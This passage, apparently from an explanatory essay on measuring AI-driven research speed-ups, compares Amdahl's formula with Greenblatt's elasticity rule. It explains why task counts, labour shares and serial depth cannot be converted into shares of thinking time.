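where the odds are p / (1 − p), the time spent on the faster activity divided by the time spent on everything else. Suppose coding takes half the time, so the odds are 1, and becomes 23.3 times faster. With σ at 0.5, the new odds are 1/√23.3, or 0.21, and coding's share falls to 17 per cent. With σ at 1 the share doesn't change, and with σ at 0 the rule agrees with Amdahl's formula. The rule also works backwards, which is useful because AI has already changed the working day of anyone who fills in a time diary now.

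An elasticity can be used in place of a share when the change in thinking speed is small. If either is set at 55 per cent, thinking 1.5 times faster gives a speed-up of 1.22 by Amdahl's formula and 1.25 by Greenblatt's rule, a difference too small for most measurements to detect. When thinking is ten times faster, the results are 2.0 and 3.5, so a forecaster has to choose between the two methods.

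### When there is no conversion

Some figures lack the information that a conversion would need, and no formula can supply it.

Counting tasks doesn't show how many hours they take, so six of a medical scientist's 14 tasks might take up most of the year or very little of it. The problem is worse for AI research, for which Epoch AI considers O*NET's task descriptions far too broad to track automation. Similarly, the brake engineers' rework totals give the number of repetitions but not how long any of them took.

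A labour-time share alone doesn't usefully limit what the elapsed-time share could be. The chemists of 1957 could have spent 46 per cent of their hours on thought and discussion whether their projects were waiting almost entirely for reactions or almost entirely for the chemists, and it is now too late to find out which was the case.

Serial depth, the number of rounds that must happen one after another, can't be converted into a share of time spent thinking either. Thinking might take up 8 per cent of the time in eleven rounds of an enzyme project, or 80 per cent. Even an accurate time share doesn't show how many rounds better thinking would remove. Measuring that requires comparing projects in which better and worse designers work on the same problem.

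The amount of work AI does is a poor guide to how much it helps. Greenblatt thinks AI doing 90 per cent of the work could be far less useful than a tenfold serial speedup, because people may still spend a lot of time learning enough to tell the AI what to do. Converting Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer into an uplift requires estimating how much the extra code was worth.

Finally, one observed speed-up isn't enough to work out both how much faster the thinking became and how strongly progress depends on it. By Greenblatt's formula, a doubling of overall AI progress fits either an uplift of 21 with an exponent on labour of 0.3 or an uplift of 3.7 with an exponent of 0.7. Inside information might help to choose between these pairs, but perhaps less than outsiders hope. METR saw the evidence that Anthropic later redacted, and reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations.
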